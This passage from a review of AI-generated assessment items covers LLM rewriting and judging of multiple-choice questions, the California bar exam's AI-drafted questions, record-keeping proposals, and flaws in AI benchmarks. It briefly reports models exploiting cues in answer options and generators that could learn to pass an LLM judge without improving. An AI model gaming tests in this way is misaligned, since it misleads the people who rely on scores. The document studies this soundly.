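Once software has flagged an item, a language model can suggest a revision in seconds. The revision may remove the flaw, leave it in place, add a new one, or change what the item tests, so somebody has to check the new version too.

### From a flag to a new version

Suppose a nursing item asks which of four drugs a nurse should *not* give to a patient with asthma. The key is propranolol, a heart drug that can narrow the airways. One distractor is salbutamol, which opens them. Software flags the negative stem, and a model suggests "Which of these drugs relieves an asthma attack?", with salbutamol as the new key.

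The suggested question breaks no rule on the 19-criterion flaw checklist, but a nurse could answer it correctly and still give the patient propranolol. A better revision is "Which of these drugs is most likely to trigger an asthma attack?" It avoids negative wording and keeps the original key and the point of the question.

A careful process for handling such an item has five steps:

1. **Suggestion.** The model receives the item, the flag and the learning objective, and proposes a rewrite.
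2. **Recheck.** Software applies the whole checklist again, not just the criterion that the item broke. In one attempt to repair questions from an AI benchmark, software found new flaws in more than half of the revised items, as Moore and Diana report.
3. **Human decision.** A subject expert compares both versions with the objective, then accepts, edits or rejects the rewrite. The expert may also decide that the flag was wrong and keep the original.
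4. **Record.** The developer stores both versions and the reasons for the decision.
5. **Pilot.** People answer the new version, as they should after any substantial revision.

Both repairs of the asthma item would pass the recheck. Only the expert's comparison with the objective would separate them.

### How well automatic rewrites work

Moore and Diana's review covers three studies in which experts judged automatic rewrites. In a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues (2025), software checked 20 macroeconomics items against six rules, GPT-4o revised them in a chain of prompts, and the system then verified the answer keys. After revision, 17 items were flawless and 18 had acceptable language, but a subject expert found that only 14 of the 20 still tested the intended content.

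At least three of the flawless items therefore tested different content from the originals, as the first asthma repair did. Counting only flaws gives a success rate of 85%, but also requiring the same content lowers it to 70% at most. With so few items, the true share of rewrites that keep their content could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A model from late 2026 might also do better than GPT-4o.

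Whether a question is "flawless" also depends on the rules. One of the six rules is to order options by length in characters, which would change "two, three, four" to "two, four, three". That order is a flaw under the 19-criterion checklist.

Düsterbeck and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose a good sequence of AI agents for revising each item, with each agent handling one quality criterion. Six experts compared its rewrites of 30 German biochemistry items with those of a pipeline that always used the same sequence. They preferred the trained system's stems but saw no advantage in its options, which is consistent with the trouble models have writing distractors.

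The gain for stems is relative to another automatic method, not to the original items. The researchers also told a small model to write the original items badly, and deliberate flaws may be easier to fix than ordinary ones. They didn't measure whether the system saved teachers time.

In the third study, Iembo and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to review questions for health students and compared 36 originals with their revised versions on 38 criteria. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference, but four of the study's authors, who had calibrated their ratings with one another, favoured the revisions.

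Calibration may have helped the authors notice real improvements that the outsiders missed, or the authors may have expected the revisions to be better. The study can't separate these explanations because the only calibrated raters were authors. Calibrating a group of outsiders and hiding from them which version was the revision would have helped to separate them.

Human editing doesn't guarantee good items either. In the Singapore study described earlier, doctors edited the generated items for clinical accuracy, local guidelines, wording and fit to the objective, but the items still seemed to discriminate only about half as well as the human-written ones. Each item had one structured round of editing by doctors who knew that AI had written it, according to Sze. The comparison didn't include the unedited drafts, so it doesn't show how much the editing helped.

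### Teachers who write with a model's help

Menze and colleagues (2026) studied 152 items by 19 teachers, who wrote some of them with help from several AI agents. The AI-supported items were flagged for more flaws. The paper's title attributes this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Moore and Diana add that the teachers interacted less when they had AI support, which fits that explanation. They also list several features of the study that prevent it from establishing the cause.

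The teachers did the tasks in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness may have affected one set of items more than the other. They also chose whether to edit, so a teacher who left a suggestion unchanged may have trusted it too much, been short of time, or had nothing to correct.

The flags are uncertain because software applied them. In a check on 30 items, 16% of its decisions differed from the consensus of human raters. On a checklist with 19 criteria, that would be about three wrong decisions per item. If the software raises more false alarms on a model's style of writing than on a teacher's, part of the difference in flags between the two is due to software error.

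Even if the flags were perfect, the model's drafts might have had more flaws to begin with. A teacher who removed half the flaws from a bad draft could still end up with a worse item than a teacher who wrote one carefully from scratch.

Researchers could isolate automation bias by giving all the teachers the same flawed drafts and telling a randomly chosen half that a colleague had written them. If the other half, who believed the drafts came from software, left more flaws in place, the likely reason would be misplaced trust in the software.

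Moore and Diana want future studies to compare reviewers working alone, with flags, with flags and explanations, and with suggested rewrites. The studies should measure how many flaws were removed, as confirmed by experts, how many new ones were introduced, and how long the reviewers took. The share of suggestions that teachers accept is a poor measure of success because it rises when they stop checking the suggestions.

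### STAIR-AIG: an expert in every round

STAIR-AIG is a review tool for generated items, designed so that an expert's corrections improve the next batch as well as the current one. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR-AIG*, describe how an item moves through it:

1. A language model writes the item.
2. Software measures features such as the variety of its vocabulary and the school grade needed to read it.
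3. An expert rates the passage, question, options and overall quality. A score of 1 means discard, 2 means revise, and 3 means ready to use with few or no changes.
4. The expert comments on the item, and suggests changes unless it is to be discarded.
5. The tool stores the ratings, comments and edits, so that developers can use them to improve the prompts or train the model.

The reading grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

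grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts a passage with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word at about grade 8. It judges words only by their syllables, so it rates "banana" as harder than "flux" and can't replace an expert who knows the pupils.

The researchers tried the tool on 24 generated items that test critical thinking. One human expert reviewed them, as did four OpenAI models with the same criteria. For the 18 multiple-choice items, the published averages and spreads imply these overall ratings:

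| Reviewer | Ready to use | Revise | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 14 or 15 | 3 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were too lenient. That is clearly true of o3-mini, which also gave every set of options the top rating. However, o1-mini rated slightly fewer items as ready than the expert did. Its average was similar to the expert's, but that doesn't show that it found problems with the same items, and it didn't discard any.

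*Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, a companion paper by Kim, Khalil and Shin, sorts the expert's objections to these 18 items for grades 7 and 8 into three groups: vague or overly technical words, answers that were too obvious, and content that took one culture's view for granted. In one item, the answer appeared word for word in the passage. The models often missed such problems, and their comments tended to address only whether an item was easy or hard.

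With only one expert, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from lenient models and how much from a severe expert. The expert's objections are more informative than the ratings, because other people can check whether an answer appears in the passage. The four models are also out of date.

The trial covered only the first round of review, so it couldn't test whether stored corrections lead to better items later, which is STAIR-AIG's main promise.

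### The Architect, the Adversary and the Judge

The pipeline in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* is designed to run without an expert. Chen and colleagues used it to write English items for 755 US school standards. In the final run, mentioned earlier in connection with incomplete answer lists, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items.

The "Architect" is a language model that drafts the item. It must name three or four likely misconceptions and link each distractor to one of them. The same model then continues the conversation as the "Adversary", with instructions to find faults rather than approve the draft. For a fill-in-the-blank item, it tries each accepted answer in the blank, suggests three to five answers that might be missing from the accepted ones, and checks whether the surrounding words give the answer away. It then outputs a corrected item. If this step fails, the pipeline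 keeps the first draft.

The "Judge" is a commercial LLM evaluator that scores the item from 0 to 1 and passes it if the score is above 0.85. The pipeline then adds to each new prompt three accepted items, three rejected ones with the Judge's reasons, and ten corrections drawn from a store of 44,844.

In the final run, 97.8% of the items passed. This is the share of items the judge accepted, which can include defective ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 items, of which 100 are defective, and the judge flags 60 of these and misses the other 40. The pass rate is 94%. The pipeline then passes the judge's objections back to the model, which stops producing the kinds of defects the judge flagged. The pass rate for the next 1,000 items is 100%, but 40 of them are still defective.

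The items in this example have improved. But the pass rate measures only how often items pass the judge's checks, so it can't show defects that the judge misses. A model might even learn to write items that pass more often but are no better.

Chen and colleagues tested this by having three other models judge a sample of 300 items, 100 of each type. These models weren't given the original verdicts and used a different set of criteria.

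| Judge | Multiple-choice | Several correct options | Fill-in-the-blank | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| The pipeline's own judge | 98% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 95% | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 67% | 87% |

The pass rate for the same items could therefore have been 87% or nearly 100%, depending on the judge. Qwen3 provided almost no check, flagging only 8.3% of an additional sample of items that the pipeline's judge had failed.

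Agreement on individual items was weak. Chen and colleagues estimate a kappa of about 0.13 between the pipeline's judge and the others at the final run's low failure rate. The three other judges didn't agree well with one another either (kappas of 0.40, 0.12 and 0.10), so the low agreement doesn't prove that the pipeline's judge is worse than the rest. When the pipeline's judge scored some items again, its verdict changed for 6.2% of the multiple-choice items and 6.6% of the fill-in-the-blank items.

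All the judges found fill-in-the-blank items the weakest type, which makes that finding more credible than any single pass rate. The researchers developed the pipeline as a whole, so the results don't show how much the Adversary contributes. They have prepared a blind check of 360 items by human raters but haven't reported its results.

### The California bar examination

The question of who checks the checker also arose with California's bar examination, which people must pass to practise law in the state. In April 2025 the State Bar of California, which runs the examination, disclosed that its psychometric contractor, ACS Ventures, had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions in the February test. The test-preparation company Kaplan had written another 100, and the remaining 48 came from an examination for first-year law students.

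According to the State Bar, review panels and a subject expert had checked beforehand that the questions were legally accurate, free of possible bias and of a suitable standard. Critics objected that ACS Ventures had both drafted questions and been responsible for evaluating how the questions performed. Human review doesn't remove that conflict of interest, because the statistical evaluation is meant to find problems that reviewers miss.

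The State Bar said that the scored questions from all sources combined exceeded its reliability target of 0.80. This is weak evidence of the AI-assisted questions' quality, because they made up only 13% of the total. Judging them would require separate figures for their difficulty and discrimination.

The California Supreme Court, which oversees the State Bar, said it had not known about the use of AI until the State Bar announced it. In May 2025 the court approved a lower passing score and directed the State Bar to return to the national multiple-choice test in July. The February examination had also suffered serious technical failures, so these decisions aren't evidence that the AI-assisted questions were bad. But the late disclosure alone damaged trust in the questions, and a record of each question's origin could have made it easy to disclose the use of AI earlier.

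### Records and certificates

The certificate proposed in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* would hold more than the fairness notes described earlier. It would also record how the item was made, what level of thinking it is meant to require and what the reviewers did. Moore and Diana also want developers to keep the original version and the rejected suggestions. Combining the two proposals, the record for the asthma item might look like this:

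| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | Model and version, prompt, date |
| Objective | Recognise drugs that are dangerous for people with asthma |
| Original and flag | "Which of these drugs should not…"; negative stem |
| Rejected suggestion | "Which of these drugs relieves…"; tests treatment instead of danger |
| Accepted suggestion | "Which of these drugs is most likely to trigger…"; same key |
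| Reviewer | Name or code, date, changes made |
| Fairness | No concerns |
| Pilot | Difficulty and discrimination of the accepted version |

Rejected suggestions may be the most useful to record. If reviewers keep rejecting rewrites for changing the objective, the developer can correct the prompt.

The certification proposal also includes a traffic-light rule for choosing which items people review. Software predicts each item's level in a scheme such as Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies thinking from remembering facts to creating something new. If the software's confidence is at least 0.90, the model has explained the level fully and there are no ethical flags, the item is green and enters the item bank without human review. If confidence is between 0.60 and 0.89 or there is a minor problem, the item is yellow and a person reviews it. If confidence is lower or there are serious problems,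 the item is red and the system discards or regenerates it.

In a trial with 500 computer science items, 198 were green, 215 yellow and 87 red. (The paper gives the green share as both 39.6%, which matches these counts, and 42%.) Instructors then reviewed 100 of the yellow items. They approved 38 unchanged and 41 after minor edits, and rejected 21. Seeing the model's explanations and the words that had influenced the software cut the average review time from 64 to 44 seconds per item.

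The time saved is useful, but the trial doesn't justify approving items automatically. The instructors reviewed a sample of yellow items but none of the 198 green ones, so nobody knows how many of those were faulty. The confidence score also applies only to an item's level of thinking, so a question could score 95% for requiring analysis even though its answer key is wrong.

A developer could check the green items cheaply by having an expert review a random sample. If all 60 items in a sample were sound, the share of faulty items among the rest would probably be below about 5%. That might be good enough for a practice quiz, but not for a licensing examination.

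### What professional and official guidance asks for

Guidance on AI-generated items is still general. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* appeared before chatbots could draft items, but its requirements apply however developers write the questions. Kim and colleagues note that guidelines from NCME and the International Test Commission also stress revision guided by expert judgement.

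The certification paper says that regulators increasingly treat educational assessment as a high-risk use of AI, and cites the European Union's AI Act. The Act's high-risk category covers systems that evaluate what students have learned or help decide who gets into a school. It is less clear that the category covers a model that only drafts questions for people to review.

Lorié and Dadey (2026) give US state education agencies more specific advice in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*. They work for the Center for Assessment, which advises states but can't impose rules on them. They see no consensus yet on the best way to generate or evaluate items, except that people need to take part in both.

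Lorié and Dadey recommend that states begin by using generative AI mainly as a tool for experts who can judge its output and can do the work another way if that output isn't good enough. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to challenge an item, or who has no alternative to it, provides little protection against flawed items.

They don't think software can take over the review. In one study they cite, a trained model classified 18% of bad reading items as good. In another, a group of models missed 17% of the medical licensing items that clinicians considered flawed. If a bank of 1,000 drafts contained 200 flawed items, error rates like these would leave about 35 undetected. Lorié and Dadey say a high-stakes programme should have no incorrect items even in its field test.

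When AI helps define what a test measures, developers should keep every version of the prompts and outputs and link each AI-generated element to the human-approved source it is based on. States can also require their contractors to disclose the sources and licences of the models they use.

Records of human edits matter for copyright as well. The US Copyright Office has said that AI-generated content without sufficient human authorship isn't eligible for protection. Testing programmes rely on copyright to get leaked questions removed from websites, so Lorié and Dadey suggest that contractors confirm people have contributed enough to each item.

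Field tests can reveal problems that reviewers miss, such as a second plausible answer or a scoring guide that doesn't distinguish neighbouring scores. They are also among the most expensive parts of test development, so developers would like to replace some of the students with model predictions. Lorié and Dadey report that models can't yet predict difficulty accurately enough for that. In one study, adding simulated answers to those of a small group of students gave better estimates than the small group alone, but worse ones than a full group.

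AI MedEd Observatory's *What Can AI Do in Medical Education?* summarizes Kıyak and colleagues' review of 71 studies. All 71 provided content evidence, but only 31 examined the internal structure of the tests and only 25 examined consequences. The summary reports time savings of up to 31-fold but concludes that the evidence doesn't support using generated items unsupervised in examinations that count.

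For state tests, Lorié and Dadey suggest a more modest use of predictions. Programmes often have more new items than they can field-test, and software could help choose those most likely to be of suitable difficulty and least likely to show DIF. Programmes would still field-test each item with students before it counted towards scores.

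## Applying the rules to questions that test AI models

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, but their makers rarely follow item-writing rules. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control.

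Flawed items can distort comparisons between models, much as they do between pupils, and developers who rely on the scores may choose the wrong model.

### How BenchMarker works

BenchMarker is a program that checks each item in three ways:

1. **Is the item online?** The program searches Google for the stem and the correct answer. GPT-5 reads the results and decides whether the item itself appears there. A page that merely states the relevant fact doesn't count.
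2. **Can a model guess the answer from the options alone?** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see the options without the stem. Each picks an answer and guesses what the question was. An item has a shortcut if the models find the key but guess the wrong question.
3. **Does the item have writing flaws?** LLM judges apply 19 prompts based on the flaw checklist. Each prompt defines one flaw and gives three flawed and three sound examples. For each flaw, the researchers chose the judge that agreed best with human labels.

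The second check needs the guessed question because a model can find the key in different ways. Suppose the options are a soda can, motor oil, medicine and Styrofoam plates. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6%. That figure may be too low, because a model that saw an item in training can also guess its question correctly.

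The 19 criteria differ slightly from the original checklist. Moore and Diana point out that BenchMarker splits the rule about focused stems in two, has no criterion for true-false series, and checks for any imbalance in option length, not just a long key.

### Flaws in twelve benchmarks

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues ran the program on up to 1,000 items from each of twelve benchmarks. As in the tests of SAQUET, they counted an item as unacceptable if it had at least two writing flaws.

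| Benchmark | Source of the items | Online | Shortcut | Two or more writing flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (mathematics) | Student exams | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| ARC | Student exams | 38% | 6% | 43% |
| AQuA | Student exams | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| MMLU | Student exams | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and AI models | 6% | 10% | 77% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 5% | 20% | 92% |
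| SocialIQA | Crowdworkers | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 96% |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 47% | 6% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | AI models | 0% | 14% | 100% |

Items from student exams had far fewer writing flaws than the others, but more of them were online, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites.

The average HellaSwag item broke about eight of the 19 rules, partly because of its format. HellaSwag gives the beginning of a description and asks for the most likely continuation, so its stems will usually break the rule that a stem should state the whole problem.

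### How reliable the judges are

The researchers tested the judges of writing flaws against 3,419 human decisions about benchmark items and 4,123 about educational items. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score on the benchmark items, 0.66, but scored only 0.39 on the educational ones.

The judge's precision was lower on the educational items mainly because flaws were rarer there. People had found a flaw in only about 8% of the educational decisions, compared with 26% of the benchmark ones, and precision falls when flaws are rare. The published figures imply that the judge found 60% of the flaws in the educational items and roughly two-thirds of those in the benchmark items. In both sets, it raised false alarms on 12–13% of the decisions where people had found no flaw. On the educational items, Gemini's accuracy was 86%, while a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93%. SAQUET,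 the older program described earlier, did better on these items (F1 of 0.52), but its developers had used them to build it.

If each of the 19 checks wrongly flagged 5% of flawless items, and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of those items would appear to have two or more flaws. BenchMarker reports the same share for the SAT items, so the SAT items may be nearly flawless. False alarms at that rate couldn't explain the figures above 90%.

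The check for online items makes the opposite error, finding only about 56% of the items that people found online. When it does flag an item, it is usually right (precision of 0.86), but an item that is online may not have been in a particular model's training data.

### Removing the flawed items

The researchers then tested ten models on all the benchmarks, with and without the items that had two or more writing flaws. For comparison, they removed the same number of items at random, repeating this 100 times. The table shows the top six models, with their ranks in brackets.

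| Model | All items | After random removal | Without flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 91.6% (1) | 95.8% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 90.8% (3) | 93.7% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 90.9% (2) | 96.1% (1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 95.3% (3) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 87.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 86.8% (6) | 92.7% (5) |

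The other four models kept their ranks. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.927 after removing flagged items and 0.986 after random removal, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Removing items that were online or had shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

This is good evidence that the choice of items can determine which of several closely matched models ranks first, but weaker evidence that the writing flaws caused the change. The flagged items made up 83% of the total, and Moore and Diana note that the remaining items may differ in content and difficulty. Random removal doesn't control for those differences.

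The judges may also have influenced the result. Gemini models applied 12 of the 19 rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first on the items that passed. This could be a coincidence, since two smaller Gemini models stayed in the last two places. But a model may be more likely to pass items whose wording it handles well, so the test would be worth repeating with other judges.

### Attempts to repair benchmarks

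Fixing one flaw often introduces another. MMLU-Pro used language models to add distractors to MMLU items, and the average score of the ten models fell from 79% to 63%. However, BenchMarker found that the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change". A model that picks the distractor loses the point even though its answer is also correct.

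The researchers also tried to repair TruthfulQA automatically. They gave three models the items and a list of each item's detected flaws, and asked for corrected versions.

| Model | Two or more flaws, before | Two or more flaws, after | No flaws, after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

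Only BenchMarker was used to check these repairs, and some of the new flaws are probably false alarms. If each item originally passed 15 of the checks, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check would give more than half of the rewrites at least one new flag by chance.

BenchMarker also didn't check whether the rewritten questions still tested the same thing. Changing what a question tests is a particular risk with TruthfulQA. One of its questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and a distractor is that watermelons grow in your stomach. A reviewer might replace that distractor as implausible, but the question is meant to test whether a model repeats such myths.

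### Which rules carry over

A second correct answer or a wrong answer key harms any test, whether people or models take it. An ambiguous stem is nearly as bad, unless the benchmark is meant to test how models handle ambiguity.

The rules against clues also apply to questions that test models, and may matter more for models than for people. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models tended to do much better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they were given no options, because they used information in the options. Adding harder distractors didn't reliably prevent this.

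"None of the above" is a poor option in tests for pupils but can be useful in tests for models. Raman and colleagues put a version of it in every item and made it the correct answer in a quarter of the four-option items. This meant that one of the other options was no longer guaranteed to be right, and seeing the options helped models less. Researchers can also use the phrase to test whether a model can detect that the right answer is missing, though the results depend on how they offer that choice.

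Rules about layout still matter for models, but for different reasons. Putting numerical options in order saves pupils time, which is help a model doesn't need, but a model's answer may change if somebody reorders the options or labels them P, Q and R instead of A, B and C. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, also lists option order among the sources of bias. Researchers can deal with this by giving a model the same item with its options in several orders, which wouldn't work with a pupil who remembers the first attempt.

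The limits on reading load mostly don't apply to tests of AI models. Long stems tire people and use up their time, but a benchmark may include them on purpose to test how well models handle long texts. Irrelevant details are still a flaw if they mislead a model when the test is meant to measure something else.

Rules about distress are the least relevant to models, because a passage about a serious illness presumably won't bring back painful memories. The passage could still distort the score if the model refuses to discuss the subject, so developers should check for refusals instead of banning the topic. Fairness rules against requiring irrelevant knowledge remain useful, because a model trained mainly on American text may incorrectly answer a mathematics item that depends on a custom from another country.

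Because test anxiety isn't a concern with models, researchers can also use scoring methods that schools tend to avoid. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six of them on 31 models. One takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option item, so that random guessing earns nothing on average. Another lets the model try again for fewer points after being told it is wrong. That method's ranking agreed best with users' preferences on LLM Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

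### The case against multiple choice

Some critics object to the multiple-choice format itself, so better items wouldn't satisfy them. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that the format tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, while users mostly want models to produce one. They report that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of HELM and 79% of OpenLLM, two well-known collections of benchmarks. They estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a set of ChatGPT conversations are for the model to evaluate or compare answers. They also argue that the format mainly rewards basic knowledge and works badly for subjective questions because several options may be defensible.

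They recommend having models answer without options or explain their choices. Some later results support these recommendations. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five models the same questions about audio recordings with and without answer options. In 19% of cases the model was right only with options, and in 6% only without them. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models answering questions about videos kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they couldn't see the video.

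The best defence of multiple-choice tests is that they are easy to score exactly, and researchers can remove much of the help that models get from the options while keeping exact scoring. Open answers usually need a judge, and *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* found that changing the judge moved the scores of the same answers by up to 14.7 points. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) favours having a model compare each open answer with a reference answer. This narrows the judge's task, but a correct answer that differs from the reference may still be marked wrong, as with the incomplete answer lists described earlier.

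Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the exact scoring but make elimination harder. They take several questions about the same text and put all their options in one list. With five four-option questions, a model has to match each question to one of 20 options. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from 1 in 1,024 to

(20 − 5)! / 20! = 1 / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1 / 1,860,480

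A model that knows the answers should score equally well in both formats, provided that no option from another question also fits. On a reading test called QuALITY, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The ordinary format therefore made the weaker model look closer to the stronger one than it was. The models' rankings changed less than their scores. Across the four text benchmarks in the main comparison, the correlation between the models' ranks in the two formats was between 0.87 and 0.97, though it was only 0.65 to 0.82 for images and video.

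Rankings can also stay the same when the options are removed altogether. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same news questions with and without options. Scores without options were about 11% to 22% lower, depending on the chatbot, but the ranking was identical.

The reply is therefore strongest when researchers want to know which model knows more, and weaker when they want to know how often a model will answer correctly without options. It doesn't help with tests of writing or programming, which have to include actual writing or programming. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber accept part of the reply. They don't want to abandon multiple choice, but recommend that benchmark makers who use it follow educators' item-writing rules.
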